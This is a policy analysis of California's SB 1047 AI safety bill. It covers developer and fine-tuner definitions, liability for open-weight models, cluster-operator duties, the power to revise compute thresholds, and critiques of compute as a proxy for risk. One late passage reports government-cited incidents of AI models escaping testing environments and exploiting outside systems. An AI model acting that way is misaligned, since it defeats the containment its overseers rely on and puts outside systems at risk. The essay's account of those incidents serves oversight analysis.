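The definition of a developer did not mention California. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, in the same way as California's data privacy law. Companies therefore could not avoid the bill by moving to Texas or Florida.

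The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also known as a16z, replied that the text contained no such condition. It argued both that the bill would unconstitutionally burden commerce between states and that developers could avoid it by leaving California, because courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. These two arguments are in tension, because a bill that applied only within California would have burdened other states much less.

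The firm was right about the text, though. California's privacy law defines a business partly by whether it does business in the state, and SB 1047 had no similar condition. A court would probably have required some connection with California, and selling access to a model there would have been an obvious one. The leading American developers all had customers in the state, so the omission would have made little difference to them.

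A foreign company that only published weights on a website is a harder case, because giving a model away to everyone, including Californians, may not amount to doing business in California. Even if it did, the Attorney General might have struggled to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

### When a fine-tuner became a developer

A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer if its own work passed both the compute test and the dollar test for fine-tuning, whether it started from the original model or from somebody else's derivative.

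Making a derivative of a covered model did not make anyone a developer, so a startup that gave its copy of a model access to a web browser would have owed none of a developer's duties. On 2 August 2024, however, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that in practice the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, because the definition of a derivative had no general minimum for compute or cost.

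The firm also complained that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributed this complaint to a misreading of "developer". That seems a little unfair, because the legislature added the dollar test for fine-tuning only later in August. The compute test already excluded small projects, however, and the firm misapplied it by counting three existing models, including GPT-4, as above the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to further training of a model that was already covered, and none of the three had started from one.

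The following cases all begin with a covered model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations, at a price of $1 per 10^18 operations:

| Who fine-tunes the model | Operations | Cost | Who becomes a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 4×10^25 | $40 million | The company |
| Two unrelated companies, one after the other | 2×10^25 each | $20 million each | Neither |
| Two affiliates that split one run | 2×10^25 each | $20 million each | Both, as a group |

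A company could have become a developer under SB 1047 by spending $40 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model that had cost $110 million to train. Before fine-tuning began, it would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. If it broke the law and harm resulted, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing "used to train the covered model". That could mean 10 percent of the company's own $40 million, or $4 million, or 10 percent of the $150 million that both rounds of training cost, or $15 million. The lower figure is more consistent with the rest of the bill, under which only the company's own fine-tuning counted toward making it a developer.

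As Mowshowitz wrote, the fine-tuner would be responsible for the resulting model. But if the original developer had ignored the risk of such fine-tuning in its protocol, it could not have relied entirely on the fine-tuner's new status.

**Two unrelated companies** that have together used 4×10^25 operations each count only their own fine-tuning, as Calvin explained. The definition of a developer supports this, since it refers to "a person" who fine-tunes with enough computing power. The same would be true of a longer chain of unconnected companies, like the five in the previous section.

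If the same company had done both rounds a year apart, a court would probably have added them together, because one person would have done all the work.

Calvin wrote that common law, the rules judges have developed through past decisions, would prevent people from coordinating their fine-tuning to evade the threshold. The bill's text addressed this more directly by counting a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person. Two affiliates that split a fine-tuning run of 4×10^25 operations are such a group, so they count as one person that has used the full amount.

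A separate provision would have helped the state collect the money if, for example, the parent company had put the work into two subsidiaries with no assets. A court would have had to disregard the corporate structure and hold the affiliates jointly and severally liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged it to limit or avoid liability, and if it would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The state could then have collected the whole amount from any one of them. Because both conditions had to be met, the provision would not have affected an ordinary group of companies with enough money to pay.

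The phrase "acting in concert" could also have applied to people who were not trying to avoid the law. Suppose several hundred volunteers pooled donated computing to fine-tune an open-weight model in a shared run that used 4×10^25 operations worth $40 million. Because they had a common plan, the group would probably have been a developer. The bill did not specify which of them had to write the protocol or hire the auditor. If the volunteers had only published their versions and improved on one another's work without a plan, they would have been more like the two unrelated companies.

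### The dispute over open-weight models

The most prominent objection to the bill concerned developers that publish their weights. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun all opposed the bill, and that opponents said developers feared liability for models that customers had modified. Put together from several critics' statements, the argument runs like this:

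1. A developer that publishes weights cannot control what other people do with them.
2. The bill would make that developer answer for other people's changes and misuse.
3. Nobody can foresee every misuse, so the developer could not protect itself.
4. The developer would also have to be able to shut down every copy, which is impossible.
5. Developers would therefore stop publishing the weights of their best models, and the researchers and small companies that depend on them would suffer.

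Nobody seriously disputed that developers lose control of published weights. The disagreement was about everything that followed.

#### Answering for other people's misuse

Li wrote that the bill would hold both the person who misused a model and its original developer liable. Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same claim in a letter to Wiener. CalChamber added in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* that a developer could be liable even if a third party had "jailbroken" the model (bypassed its safeguards). In his newsletter letter *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, Ng objected that people who build large models might be liable for what others did with them.

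The original developer kept some responsibility. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote that people who tinkered with open models would have no duties, because the requirements fell only on whoever had trained the original.

But a stranger's misuse of a model did not by itself make the developer liable. The state would have had to show that the developer had violated one of its duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care. Those duties of care concerned critical harms, so a developer did not have to stop people from using its model to write scam emails. Harm did not count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. The developer also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. According to the sponsors' *Section-By-Section Summary*, that would often depend on whether the culprit could have done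 the same thing without the developer's help.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, accordingly told Li that the op-ed did not match what the bill required.

Wiener also argued that the bill added little to existing law. People harmed by an AI model of any size could already sue its developer for negligence, while only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was limited, because most software comes with a contract, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract applies. This is a fair point about businesses that lose money when their software fails, but it is much less convincing for victims of a biological weapon, who would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer. The firm also pointed out, more convincingly, that the bill's protocols, audits and penalties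 based on computing costs were new.

#### Foreseeing every misuse

SB 1047 never required developers to have perfect foresight. When Li wrote on 6 August that developers, and especially "budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every possible use of their models, the bill required them to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. Under its text, this did not mean full or practical certainty. Budding coders would also rarely have trained a covered model.

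Brookings thought that the change to "reasonable care" later that month probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty. The August amendments also listed what a court should consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol, and whether the developer had followed it
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

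None of these was conclusive, so a developer with an excellent protocol could still have lost in court. But a developer that had tested its model against the obvious modifications and done at least as much as its competitors would have had a strong defence.

#### Shutting down copies

The critics had a better case on the shutdown duty than supporters admitted, because the wording changed several times. A full shutdown always included stopping the model itself, but the versions differed on whose copies it had to reach:

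| Version | Copies that a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| February | All copies and derivatives on machines in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| Early June | Those on machines held by the original developer or a cluster operator |
| Late June | "A covered model", plus any derivatives that the developer controlled |
| Enrolled | Covered models and derivatives, in both cases only if the developer controlled them |

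In the February text, "a person" could have meant anyone. Wiener wrote in July that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". The original wording does not really support the first claim. The amendment also created a new problem, because it limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but put no such limit on covered models. Andreessen Horowitz concluded from this that developers had to be able to shut down covered models they did not control.

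Brookings considered the late June text ambiguous. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so a published copy on someone else's computer should have been exempt, but it could also be read as "a covered model". In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (11 August 2024), Wiener again told Lofgren that the bill was clear. Later that month, the legislature resolved the ambiguity by adding the missing words.

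Lofgren also worried that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer could "pull the plug at any time". The final text removed this concern for open-weight models, at least with respect to the original developer. When customers use a model through its developer's website, the developer can switch off access anyway.

#### Whether developers would stop publishing weights

The August changes therefore resolved the objection about shutdown and narrowed the one about liability. They left open whether a developer could ever take reasonable care while publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.

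Brookings noted that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this could hardly have relied on those safeguards. If its tests showed that the model could provide serious help with a biological weapon once the safeguards were gone, a jury might well have found that publishing the model was unreasonable. The developer could have sold access to the model through a website with much less risk, because it could have kept the safeguards in place and watched for misuse.

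The critics were right that the bill would have discouraged open release of models of this kind. A follow-up letter on the website of the Democrats on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology maintained this objection and warned that open development might move to another state or country. The critics were much less persuasive about models without such capabilities, whose developers would mainly have had to do the testing and paperwork.

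Supporters did not see the discouragement as a defect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024), a lifelong supporter of open source, wrote that open source was not "an end in itself", and pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to produce child sexual abuse material, in violation of its developer's terms. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI went further than the bill, proposing that developers of frontier systems pay for the harm they caused even if they had been careful.

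Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended monitoring the risks. Mozilla (2024), which develops the open-source browser Firefox, wanted responsibility to reflect each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. That principle supports the final shutdown rule. It does not clearly favour either side on liability, because the person who modifies a model causes any harm most directly, but only the original developer can decide not to publish the original model.

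The remaining disagreement was about evidence and values. People who expected models above the threshold to be safe for years saw a burden with no benefit, while those who expected dangerous capabilities soon thought a developer should have to justify an irreversible release.

### Operators of large computing clusters

The bill imposed duties on cluster operators when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, even if the operators never trained a model themselves. Wiener wanted to keep malicious people from getting such computing through deception, and the rules resemble the know-your-customer rules for banks.

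The operator of a computing cluster had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to repeat these checks before each later use of enough computing power to train such a model, and log the IP addresses the customer used for access. It had to keep these records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request. The fines were small by the industry's standards, at up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one, and $10 million in total for related violations.

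CalChamber objected that operators would have to predict whether a prospective customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The enrolled text changed "deploy" to "train". Intent to train is easier to judge from the size and length of a booking, but operators still had to assess the customer's intentions.

The text set no period for counting a customer's computing. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s, at the 40 percent efficiency used earlier, needs about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so almost any large customer has the resources to train a covered model if given enough time. The most workable approach would have been to count the computing that the customer had booked.

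A customer might also have split a training run among several operators so that none of them saw all of it. The fine-tuning threshold would have made this harder. If a customer divided 10^26 operations equally among three operators, each would supply about 3.3×10^25, enough to create a covered model by fine-tuning. The customer would have needed at least four operators to stay below the threshold with each, and training one model across four separate data centres is technically difficult.

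Operators also had to be able to shut down any resources that such a customer was using "to train or operate models". If a company ran an open-weight model on a rented cluster of this size, the cluster operator had to be able to stop it, even though the original developer did not. Cloud companies can already cut off customers who do not pay, so the capability itself would have cost them little. The bill did not specify when they had to use it.

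## Changing the thresholds from 2027

SB 1047 set its compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning only until the end of 2026. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set both by regulation and reviewed them every year. It could not have changed the cost thresholds, which were $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning. A newly trained model had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered, so the agency could have narrowed coverage by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have added only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

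### The yearly procedure

The California Legislature's enrolled text, combined with the state's ordinary rules for making regulations, would have led to roughly these steps:

1. The agency drafts a regulation with two numbers, one for original training and one for fine-tuning.
2. It publishes the draft and takes comments from the public, normally for at least 45 days.
3. The Board of Frontier Models, a new body within the agency, approves or rejects the regulation.
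4. If the board approves, the new numbers replace the old ones.

The bill required the agency to issue its first regulation by 1 January 2027 and another every year after that. If the agency missed the first deadline, the thresholds of 10^26 and 3×10^25 operations would have stayed in force until it adopted a regulation. The bill had no similar rule for later years, but a regulation normally remains in force until another replaces it.

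The default rule had a small gap. It kept the original numbers only until the agency "adopted" a regulation, but an adopted regulation needed the board's approval to take effect. If the agency had adopted one in December 2026 and the board had approved it in March 2027, the text, read literally, would have left California with no compute test from January to March. A court would almost certainly have kept the old numbers in force, since the default rule was meant to prevent such an interruption.

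The board would have had nine members. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members of any background.

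The enrolled text gave the board a veto over the agency's thresholds, although the Future of Life Institute described the board's role as advisory. Board members could not have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the industry member could hardly have come from a leading developer. Members also had to be free of outside influence, although whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time. Because the governor also appoints the head of the agency, the governor would have had considerable influence over both the agency's proposal and the board's vote.

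### The standard and the evidence

The new definition had to reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". It also had to apply to models that posed a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harms. In choosing the numbers, the agency had to consider three matters:

- how much computing power developers had used to train covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm
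- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies

The item on dangerous models did not mention dangerous models below the threshold, which would have been the best evidence for lowering it, or covered models that had proved harmless, which would have been the best evidence for raising it. The bill's 5 June text had called for evidence about covered models both with and without hazardous capabilities. The agency could still have used both kinds of evidence, because it had to reflect the scientific literature, but the bill did not specifically require it to look for harmless models.

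The agency might also have had trouble getting the evidence. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed giving the power over thresholds to a Frontier Model Division, a specialised office within the agency that would also have received developers' safety protocols, yearly certifications and incident reports. In August the legislature dropped the division, expanded the board from five members to nine and gave the power to the agency itself. The reports went instead to the Attorney General, who did not have to share them. Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports but could remove trade secrets and details that might endanger public safety.

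### Why the committee proposed the power

Under the 5 June text, the division could only issue guidance on how to tell whether a model was covered. The committee wanted the division to be able to change the thresholds because the original numbers might prove too high or too low.

The committee first worried that models trained with only 10^25 operations might become dangerous. It also thought that models of 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". It wrote that in five years there might be models of 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 operations, and that testing the smaller ones rigorously might make no sense. Raising the threshold would at least keep the division from being overwhelmed.

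The committee conflated a model's danger with its size relative to other models. A model does not become harmless because someone else has trained a larger one. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help a novice make a biological weapon, it can still do so when models trained with 10^29 exist, although better defences might by then have reduced the danger.

The wording of the standard would have affected where the agency set the threshold. The committee's June text required the definition to apply to models posing the "greatest risk", a relative standard. If 100 models exceeded 10^26 operations and all of them were dangerous, the division could have raised the threshold until it covered only the worst ten. The enrolled text changed "greatest" to "significant", so the agency would have had to keep covering all 100, to the extent that an operation count could identify them. If none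 of the 100 were dangerous, the June wording would still have applied to the riskiest few, while the enrolled wording would have supported a much higher threshold.

### Why the power worked mainly upward

Whatever compute threshold the agency chose, a newly trained model would be covered only if its training cost more than $100 million. If computing cost $0.25 per 10^18 operations, $100 million would buy 4×10^26 operations, so a compute threshold below that number would not affect which new models were covered.

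The table shows how many operations would have made a new model covered, depending on the price of computing and the agency's choice:

| Price per 10^18 operations | Agency chooses 10^25 | Agency chooses 10^26 | Agency chooses 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5×10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $1.00 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $0.25 | 4×10^26 | 4×10^26 | 10^27 |

Raising the compute test to 10^27 increases the effective threshold at every price in the table. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 has an effect only at $2, where the threshold falls by half rather than by nine tenths.

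The power was therefore badly suited to the committee's first worry. At $1 per 10^18 operations, training a model with 10^25 operations costs $10 million, a tenth of what the dollar test required, so the agency could not have covered such a model unless computing cost more than ten times as much. The committee accepted that the legislature might one day have to change the dollar figure, but training the smaller models that it used to justify the power already cost far less than that figure in 2024.

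The agency would have had more room to lower the fine-tuning test. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so the agency could have cut the test to that level, a third of the original 3×10^25. At $0.25, $10 million buys 4×10^25 operations, so the original test would already have been irrelevant.

Unlike a lower training threshold, a lower fine-tuning threshold would have shifted responsibility from the original developer to those who modified its model, because more of them would have counted as developers themselves. If the agency had instead raised the fine-tuning threshold from 3×10^25 to 10^26 operations, companies that fine-tune models would have faced lighter regulation, but those that publish weights would have had to consider much heavier modifications by strangers.

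In August 2024, Mowshowitz predicted that by January 2027 the agency could raise the compute tests but not lower them. Prices fell less than this prediction required. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour, with chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, the agency's options would have been as follows:

| Arithmetic | Lowest effective training test | Lowest effective fine-tuning test |
|---|---|---|
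| 16-bit | 5.2×10^25 | 5.2×10^24 |
| 8-bit | 1.04×10^26 | 1.04×10^25 |

Mowshowitz was just about right for training in 8-bit arithmetic, but with 16-bit training, and with fine-tuning in general, the agency could still have lowered the thresholds considerably. Newer chips would have left it less room to do so.

Supporters used the fixed dollar amounts as a selling point. The Future of Life Institute promised that there would "always" be a $100 million threshold for training and a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. A later legislature could have changed these amounts, but no official could have extended the bill to cheaper models by regulation.

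### Wording that needed care

The bill was inconsistent about whether fine-tuning had to meet or exceed the agency's new threshold. The section on the agency's powers referred to a training threshold that a model must "exceed" and a fine-tuning threshold that it must "meet". But the definition of a covered model that would have applied from 2027 required fine-tuning that "exceeds" the agency's threshold. If the agency had set the threshold at 2×10^25 operations, a fine-tuning run of exactly that size would have met it without exceeding it. The agency could have removed the inconsistency by writing "more than 2×10^25".

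The definition for original training was worded even more loosely. From 2027, it described a model "trained using a quantity of computing power determined by" the agency, without the words "greater than". Read alone, that could mean a model trained with exactly the chosen quantity, which would be absurd. The word "exceed" in the other section shows that the legislature meant a model trained with more than that quantity.

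It is less clear what else the agency could have included in its regulations. Its power to determine a "quantity of computing power" arguably included the power to say how to count it, so the agency might have been able to decide whether operations used to generate synthetic data count towards the total. It probably could not have set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, as Biden's order did, because the bill referred to a single "initial compute threshold".

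The bill also had no rule for models already trained when a threshold changed. If a company had trained a model with 2×10^26 operations in 2025 and the agency had raised the threshold to 10^27 in 2027, the model would apparently have stopped being covered. Its developer could then have ended the audits and incident reports, even if millions of people still used the model. If the model later helped someone cause mass casualties, the state might have been unable to sue under the bill, because a critical harm had to come from a covered model or a derivative of one.

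Lowering the threshold would have caused the opposite problem. If a model had been trained in 2026 with 8×10^25 operations at a cost of $150 million, and the agency had then lowered the threshold to 6×10^25, the model would have become covered even though its developer had never written a protocol. Courts generally presume that new rules do not apply to past conduct, so the developer would probably not have been punished for the missing protocol, but it might still have had to start audits and report incidents. The agency could have avoided most of these disputes by applying each new threshold only to training that began after a stated date.

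### What the agency would have faced in late 2026

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first publicly known model above 10^26 operations. In its central scenario, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the start of 2027, it projected about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

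*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used much of the same data but a different method. It started from the total computing power available for AI and estimated how companies would divide it among models of different sizes. Its median forecast was 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 45 to 148. It also forecast that the number of new models exceeding that threshold would grow each year.

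These are forecasts from spring 2025, and they do not match the bill's categories exactly. Epoch AI counts a model and its later versions once if they share a main training run, which resembles SB 1047's treatment of lightly modified copies as derivatives. But SB 1047 would have counted a heavily fine-tuned version as a new covered model, and it would have covered unannounced models too. On the other hand, the dollar test would have excluded some models just above 10^26 operations, and some foreign developers would have had no connection with California.

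The agency could not have resolved this by looking up each model's training compute, because developers often keep it secret. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5×10^26 operations to train, but it calls the figure speculative and gives a likely range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, so the model could have been on either side of the threshold. When Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. To set a threshold that followed risk, the agency would have needed the developers' own figures.

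Thirty covered models would probably have been manageable. The committee had worried about overwhelming the Frontier Model Division, but under the final bill developers hired their own auditors and no state office had to review every certification. There would also have been fewer companies than models, since the largest developers train several. It would have been harder to justify treating two hundred models as a small, exceptional group. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that current laws that use 10^26 operations have this problem, because developers of fairly harmless models will have to pay for audits and reports meant for a handful of systems.

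Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far could keep the number of covered models small. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of that run would take in a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The agency could have approximated this in its yearly regulations, for example by setting the next year's threshold at 3×10^26 operations if the largest known run had used 3×10^27. The June standard of "greatest risk" would have suited such a rule well. Under the final standard, the agency would first have needed evidence that the models no longer covered had stopped posing a significant risk.

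That would have been difficult to argue by late 2026. In November, weeks before the first regulation would have been due, the same agency published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The agency's secretary, Nick Maduros, said "more oversight and transparency are urgently needed".

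An agency with these views would probably have left the training test at 10^26 or tried to lower it. Federal law would have offered little guidance, since Trump had revoked Biden's order. The "widely accepted" standards also differed, with three American states using 10^26 and the European Union using 10^25. Even if the agency had preferred the European number, it could not have extended the bill that far because of the dollar test.

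### Adaptability and uncertainty

The main argument for delegating the power is speed. Within two and a half years of the bill's passage, the expected number of models above 10^26 operations had gone from zero to about 30. To respond to such changes, a legislature has to negotiate a new bill each time, which gives companies and advocacy groups a chance to reopen the rest of the law, while an agency can change one number and publish its reasons. The committee also stressed that the power was "considerably constrained" by the standard and by the fixed dollar amount.

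The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told the committee that SB 1047 created "significant regulatory uncertainty and therefore high compliance costs". They meant the whole bill, but a threshold that could change every January would have made planning harder. A large training run takes months to prepare and months to complete. A company that reserved its chips in the summer might have learned in December that its model would be covered and that it needed the protocol, security measures and shutdown capability in place before training began.

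The risk would have depended on a company's budget. No regulation could have brought a company under the training test if it spent less than $100 million on computing for a new model. Companies were at risk if they spent more than this but used fewer than 10^26 operations. At the October 2026 H100 price and with 16-bit arithmetic, that meant training with between 5.2×10^25 and 10^26 operations. Such companies could afford to prepare a protocol in case the threshold fell.

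Companies that fine-tuned covered models had more reason to worry. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a company that spent $15 million on fine-tuning would have used 1.5×10^25 operations, half the original threshold. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, the company would have become a developer, subject to yearly audits and all the other duties. For a project of that size, the cost of compliance could have influenced whether to go ahead.

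The uncertainty came almost entirely from the power to lower the thresholds. Raising them would rarely have hurt a company, except when a higher fine-tuning threshold made it responsible for other people's modifications. The agency could have reduced the uncertainty by announcing each number a year in advance, but it would then have reacted more slowly to a newly discovered danger. The bill did not require such notice or list predictability among the matters to consider.

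California chose more certainty about coverage in a successor bill, SB 53. In 2025, legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Department of Technology now only recommends changes to the legislature, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them.

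## Were training compute and cost the right test?

SB 1047 used computing operations and their price to pick out the models that might cause critical harm. The case for this choice has four premises:

1. The risk of critical harm rises with a model's general capability.
2. General capability rises with training compute.
3. A developer can know its training compute before training starts.
4. A company that spends heavily on training can afford safety duties.

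The compute test needs the premises about capability and advance knowledge, and the dollar test needs the one about spending.

Two papers from 2024 set out most of the scholarly dispute. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* called the thresholds then in use "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker ran Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, which also published a shorter version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defended compute as a first filter. In their scheme, a compute threshold determines which models deserve a closer look, and the results of that look determine what the developer has to do. Both papers focus on Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act, but their arguments also apply to SB 1047, which took its compute figure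 from the order.

### Risk and general capability

A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Heim and Koessler argue that risk grows with capability because a more capable model can serve more dangerous purposes. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more damage.

Events in 2026 support the point about misuse. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security, but that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with greater cyber capabilities than any before it, changed how they talked about AI.

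But risk depends on more than capability. Heim and Koessler accept that much also depends on who wants to do harm, how well society can defend itself, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Hooker adds that two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in danger if only one has had safety training, a difference that an operation count does not measure.

This is a strong objection to using compute to measure risk, but a weaker one to using it to decide who has to run tests. Under SB 1047, the developer of the safer model would have found it easier to show that it had taken reasonable care. Someone could also remove the safety training from a published model, so a regulator has some reason to start from what the model can do without that training.

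Hooker also points out that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private training data, and that these problems appear far below 10^25 operations. That is a good reason to have other laws, but it doesn't count against a bill about mass casualties and $500 million disasters.

### Capability and training compute

The evidence for the link between compute and capability comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that describe how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. These laws have held over a wide range of model sizes. Models with lower error usually perform better on practical tasks, but the improvement is not always smooth, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

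Compute is therefore connected to risk through three links. Compute predicts error, error predicts capability, and capability predicts risk. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of these links is perfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

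Hooker disputes the link between compute and capability by citing small models that beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Better data, better training methods and new model designs explain most such gains.

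These comparisons are based on parameters, but SB 1047 counted operations. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much data as a 176-billion-parameter model uses the same amount of training compute. Some of the small models' success came from longer training, which counts toward a compute threshold. The leaderboard still shows real progress, but it exaggerates how much the link between capability and compute had weakened.

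Hooker's objection that any exact threshold had little scientific support is harder to answer. Nobody had shown that anything in particular happens at 10^26 operations. Researchers could predict a model's error fairly well, but not which abilities it would have, and many scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models.

Wiener had argued that nobody had experience with models above 10^26, not that danger begins there. Heim and Koessler give the same reason for putting a threshold just above the largest existing models, because the abilities of models beyond that point are the hardest to predict. On this view, Hooker's evidence that prediction fails is an argument for testing. However, this reasoning does not explain why a state should choose 10^26 over 5×10^25. As training runs grow, 10^26 also stops marking the limit of developers' experience, and by 2026 they had plenty of experience above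 it.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence published by the newsletter Transformer, conceded that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones but noted that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. It argued that new dangers would therefore probably appear in the largest models first. The bill depended most on this claim, which is narrower than the claim that all capable models are large.

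### Reasoning, efficiency and distillation since 2024

Developers can improve a model after its main training run without adding much to its operation count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. On those figures, an improved model trained with 5×10^24 to 2×10^25 operations could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26. They doubt that improvements would let small models overtake models several generations larger, because developers can apply the same methods to the larger models. They also suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin.

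The main development since then has been the use of more computation when a model answers. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, came out in September 2024, the month of the veto. A model can write out intermediate steps, or produce many answers and keep the best. These methods don't change the model's weights, so they don't add to its training compute.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, and software can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), and 500 give more than 99 percent. Running the model more times would therefore have made it far more likely to solve the problem without changing its training compute or its legal status under SB 1047.

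How much this matters depends on the price of an attempt. At 30 cents each, 100 attempts cost $30. If the price per attempt fell to a hundredth of its current level, 100 attempts would cost 30 cents, and almost any user could afford them, even though the model's training compute had not changed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes more efficient training as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute, because it keeps lowering the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability.

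Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it, and at most about 14 percent in a large model. That reason is weaker now because, by 2025, some developers were using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A threshold can still work if the law counts these later stages of training. Compute used to run a finished model is a more basic problem, because no count of training compute includes it.

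Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation and computation at the time of use among the ways to get more capability than a model's training compute would suggest. The student in the earlier example took 6×10^24 operations to train, 6 percent of SB 1047's threshold, but much of its ability would come from a teacher whose training compute was well above the threshold.

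Research since 2024 has therefore weakened some parts of the premise about compute more than others. Most dangerous abilities probably still appear first in the largest training runs, but those runs are a poor guide to where the abilities will spread. A compute threshold can provide early warning, but it cannot contain an ability once smaller models have acquired it. SB 1047 put no duties on the developers of those smaller models unless the models themselves met the bill's tests for coverage.

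### Knowing the number before training

Developers can estimate in advance how many operations a large training run will take, but they cannot know a model's benchmark scores or number of users before it exists. Outsiders can also partly check the operation count, since a cloud company knows how much computing it supplied without seeing the customer's data or model design.

Hooker replies that the laws left too much undefined about how to count compute. Hooker adds systems built from several models to the problems of synthetic data and staged training, which earlier sections covered. If a company trained five models with 4×10^25 operations each and averaged their answers, no single model would pass 10^26, but together they would have used 2×10^26. SB 1047 defined artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system", so a court could have treated the combination as one model, but the more natural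 reading is that there are five.

Heim and Koessler consider the exact counting method unimportant because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30 percent equals a little over two months of growth. The widest gap in the earlier example, from 8.5×10^25 operations for pre-training alone to 1.25×10^26 for the whole project, equals just over three months. That should reassure a regulator monitoring the whole industry, but it would not have helped a company whose model was covered under one method and exempt under another.

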